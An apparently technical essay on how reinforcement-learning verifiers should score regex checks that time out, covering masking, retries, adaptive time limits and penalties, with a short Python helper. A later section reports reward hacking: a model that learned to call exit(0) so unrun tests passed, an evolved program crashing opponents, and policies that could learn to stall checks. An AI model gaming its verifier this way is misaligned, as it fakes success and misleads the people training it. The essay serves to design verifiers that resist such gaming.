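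Masked outputs can become more common without any reward, as a small model shows. Suppose a policy produces correct answers 25% of the time, wrong answers 62.5% of the time and stalls 12.5% of the time, as in the group of eight. Training adjusts one number for each kind of output, and a softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. With stalls masked, a single update of size 1 makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. As long as wrong answers outnumber correct ones, this frees more probability than the correct answers take up, and stalls get part of the rest. Their share rises from 12.5% to 13.6%. If stalls score 0 instead, their share falls slightly, to 12.4%. A real policy shares its parameters between all kinds of output, so the effect could be larger, smaller or reversed.

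Most of this evidence concerns attempts that the policy did not finish. Such an attempt may contain a lot of good work, and penalising all of it can do harm. When a regex check stalls, however, the output is complete, and its text or pattern often causes the stall. If training masks these outputs, the policy can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by writing something the verifier cannot finish checking. DeepSWE also treated the two cases differently, masking unfinished attempts but giving slow tests a 0.

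### Stalls that are not the policy's fault

Masking makes more sense when the machine caused the timeout. Suppose the group of eight has two correct answers, and a hardware fault interrupts the check on one of them. If the verifier scores it 0, that answer's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, so training pushes the policy away from a correct answer. The same can happen to a correct answer that is slow to check, such as a long algebraic expression or a program that needs six minutes when the limit is five.

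The lowest score should therefore come last, after the verifier has tried to rule out other causes:

1. **Find the cause.** A missing library, a crashed machine or a reference answer that the verifier cannot parse says nothing about the output. The developers should repair the fault and run the check again, or mask the sample if they cannot.
2. **Try once more in a new process.** If 1% of checks fail at random because of the machine, and the failures are independent, only 0.01% will fail twice.
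3. **Give the lowest score.** An output that stalls again in a clean process is probably the cause.

Geng and colleagues separated causes similarly. Their mask excluded infrastructure timeouts. In an earlier audit of their tasks, they also excluded verifier crashes, missing reference files and malformed rewards from the results, but counted timeouts caused by the model as failures.

Running out of memory has also been treated as an infrastructure error. A reward verifier should be more careful, because an output can use up memory on purpose or by accident. If one check exceeds its own memory cap while the rest of the machine is fine, the output is more likely than the infrastructure to be the cause.

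Retrying every stalled check can take a lot of time. In the coding experiments in *RollPacker* (2025), a paper on a system for speeding up reinforcement learning, about 5% of prompts hit a limit of 30 seconds per test and received a reward of zero. These waits stretched the reward stage to nearly 22% of total training time.

RollPacker shortens the wait by adjusting the limit to the task:

limit = min(max(*T*min, λ × *T*anchor), *T*max)

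Here *T*anchor is a reference running time for the task and λ is a safety factor that allows for a busy processor. The other two values keep the limit within a fixed range. The limit saves time on outputs that would fail anyway, but increases the risk that an unusually slow correct answer scores zero. Developers can measure that risk by rerunning a sample of the stopped checks with a long limit.

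A verifier can avoid most useless retries by looking at how much processor time the check used. If the check hit its CPU limit, a second run will almost certainly end the same way. If it hit the wall-clock limit after using very little CPU time, a second run is worthwhile. The simplest version retries every undecided check once, using the `run_limited` function and `Result` values from earlier:

```python
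def reward_or_lowest(score, args, lowest):
    for attempt in range(2):             # a new process each time
        result = run_limited(score, args)
        if result is not Result.UNDECIDED:
            return result
    return lowest                        # the worst finished total
```

The `score` function returns either a number or `Result.UNDECIDED`. The caller must supply `lowest` explicitly, so a developer who changes the score for a wrong answer is less likely to forget the timeout. Known machine faults should raise an error outside this function, where the training program can pause or mask the sample.

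### Should a stall score even less?

The rule also allows a stall to score less than the worst answer. *Timely Machine* (2026), which trains models to work within a time limit, gives a reward of 0 if the policy runs late, but a small fixed reward for a wrong answer that is on time and in the right format.

Scoring a stall below a wrong answer lets the policy learn from the stall even when every other answer in the group is wrong. If both score 0, a group of seven wrong answers and one stall has no variation in reward, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the stall. If the wrong answers score 0 and the stall scores anything lower, the stall's advantage is −2.65.

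But the seven wrong answers then get +0.38 each, so training makes them more likely just because the verifier could finish checking them. The effect is milder when some answers are correct. In the last row of the table, scoring a stall at −1 raises the wrong answers' advantage from −0.58 to −0.21, so training discourages them less. With a penalty of −1, wrong answers get a positive advantage whenever stalls outnumber correct answers, because the group's mean is then below zero. This happens, for example, with two correct answers, three wrong ones and three stalls.

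A penalty can also teach the policy to avoid risk. *AgriManager* (2026) describes a farming simulation in which doing nothing earns a small, reliable reward, while any intervention lowers the reward at first and pays off only if yield rises enough. Some policies settled on doing nothing. When all four attempts at a prompt did the same thing, they earned the same reward and training discarded the prompt, which left no training signal to change the policy. The simulation involved no regexes or timeouts, but a heavy penalty on stalls could similarly teach a policy that writes patterns to avoid nested repetition, even on tasks that require it.

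Penalties also tend to apply to the wrong outputs. Geng and colleagues checked a penalty they had decided to turn off and found it had applied to 28% of samples in one run. Of 142 cases, 119 had already failed, so the penalty mostly penalized failures a second time. It also applied to finished attempts with a perfect score.

Developers who want a stall to rank below finished answers can raise the scores of finished answers instead of lowering the stall's score. In *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains models to research questions on the web, a run that breaks a rule about tool calls scores zero. Valid runs can lose points for other behaviour, such as repeated searches, but their total never drops below zero, so penalties cannot push a valid run below one that breaks the rule. The drawback is that all valid runs whose penalties exceed their credit get the same score.

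For most regex checks, it is better to start by giving a stall the same score as the worst finished answer. This never rewards a stall, and it keeps the difference between right and wrong answers as large as possible. If the share of stalls still rises during training, switching to a linear-time engine addresses the cause, while a larger penalty mostly redistributes the advantages.

### Have policies exploited unfinished checks?

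Learning systems have already benefited from evaluations that did not finish. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman and colleagues describe a competition between programs that played a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program, produced by simulated evolution, made moves at extremely distant positions. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include each move, ran out of memory and crashed, so the evolved program won by default.

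OpenAI researchers described a closer parallel in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). During training on programming tasks, a model learned to end the program early with `exit(0)`. By convention, an exit code of 0 means success, so the verifier accepted the code even though some tests had never run.

In both cases, the evaluation counted an unfinished process as a win. Neither case involved a regex, and verl's developers wrote their guard for accidental stalls. But training can reinforce accidental stalls too. At the rate assumed earlier for MindSpeed RL, a stall occurs about every two or three training steps, and each one that gets a positive advantage makes further stalls slightly more likely.

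In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse how this kind of growth works when a verifier accepts wrong answers. In their model, the verifier accepts a share *p* of all outputs, and a share *q* of the accepted ones are wrong, so the share that are both accepted and correct is *p*(1 − *q*). Training raises *p*, which is the average reward, but does not directly affect *q*. If *p* rises from 40% to 50% while *q* rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward goes up, but the share of outputs that are both accepted and correct falls from 36% to 35%.

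They show that two effects determine whether *q* grows:

- Wrong answers that the verifier accepts contribute to the update in proportion to their share. The more common they already are, the more they reinforce themselves.
- The changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. This effect can work in either direction. If it is strong enough in the opposite direction, it can make *q* fall.

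The second effect could easily arise when a policy writes patterns, because a policy that gets better at hard tasks also writes more nested repetition. If the verifier counts stalls as successes, the policy could stall more often as it improves at the real task.

The problem would not be visible in the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that no program can detect accepted wrong answers from the prompts, outputs and rewards alone, even with access to the policy's parameters, because the verifier would have given exactly the same rewards if all the accepted answers had been right. More data from the same verifier does not help, for the same reason.

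Stalls are easier to handle than other verifier errors because the verifier can detect when a check did not finish. Logging these undecided results separately will show a rise in stalls that would not be visible in the average reward.

For errors that the verifier cannot recognise, Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of the accepted answers to check whether they are correct, then using the results to adjust the updates. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced the number of accepted wrong answers and increased the number of correct ones.

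Their proofs assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Giving stalled outputs the lowest score can break that assumption, since some of them may be correct. An audit can also estimate how many are. For a regex check, developers can rerun a sample of the stalled searches with a much longer time limit, or on a linear-time engine that gives the same verdicts on finished searches. If many of the outputs are correct, the original limit is too short.
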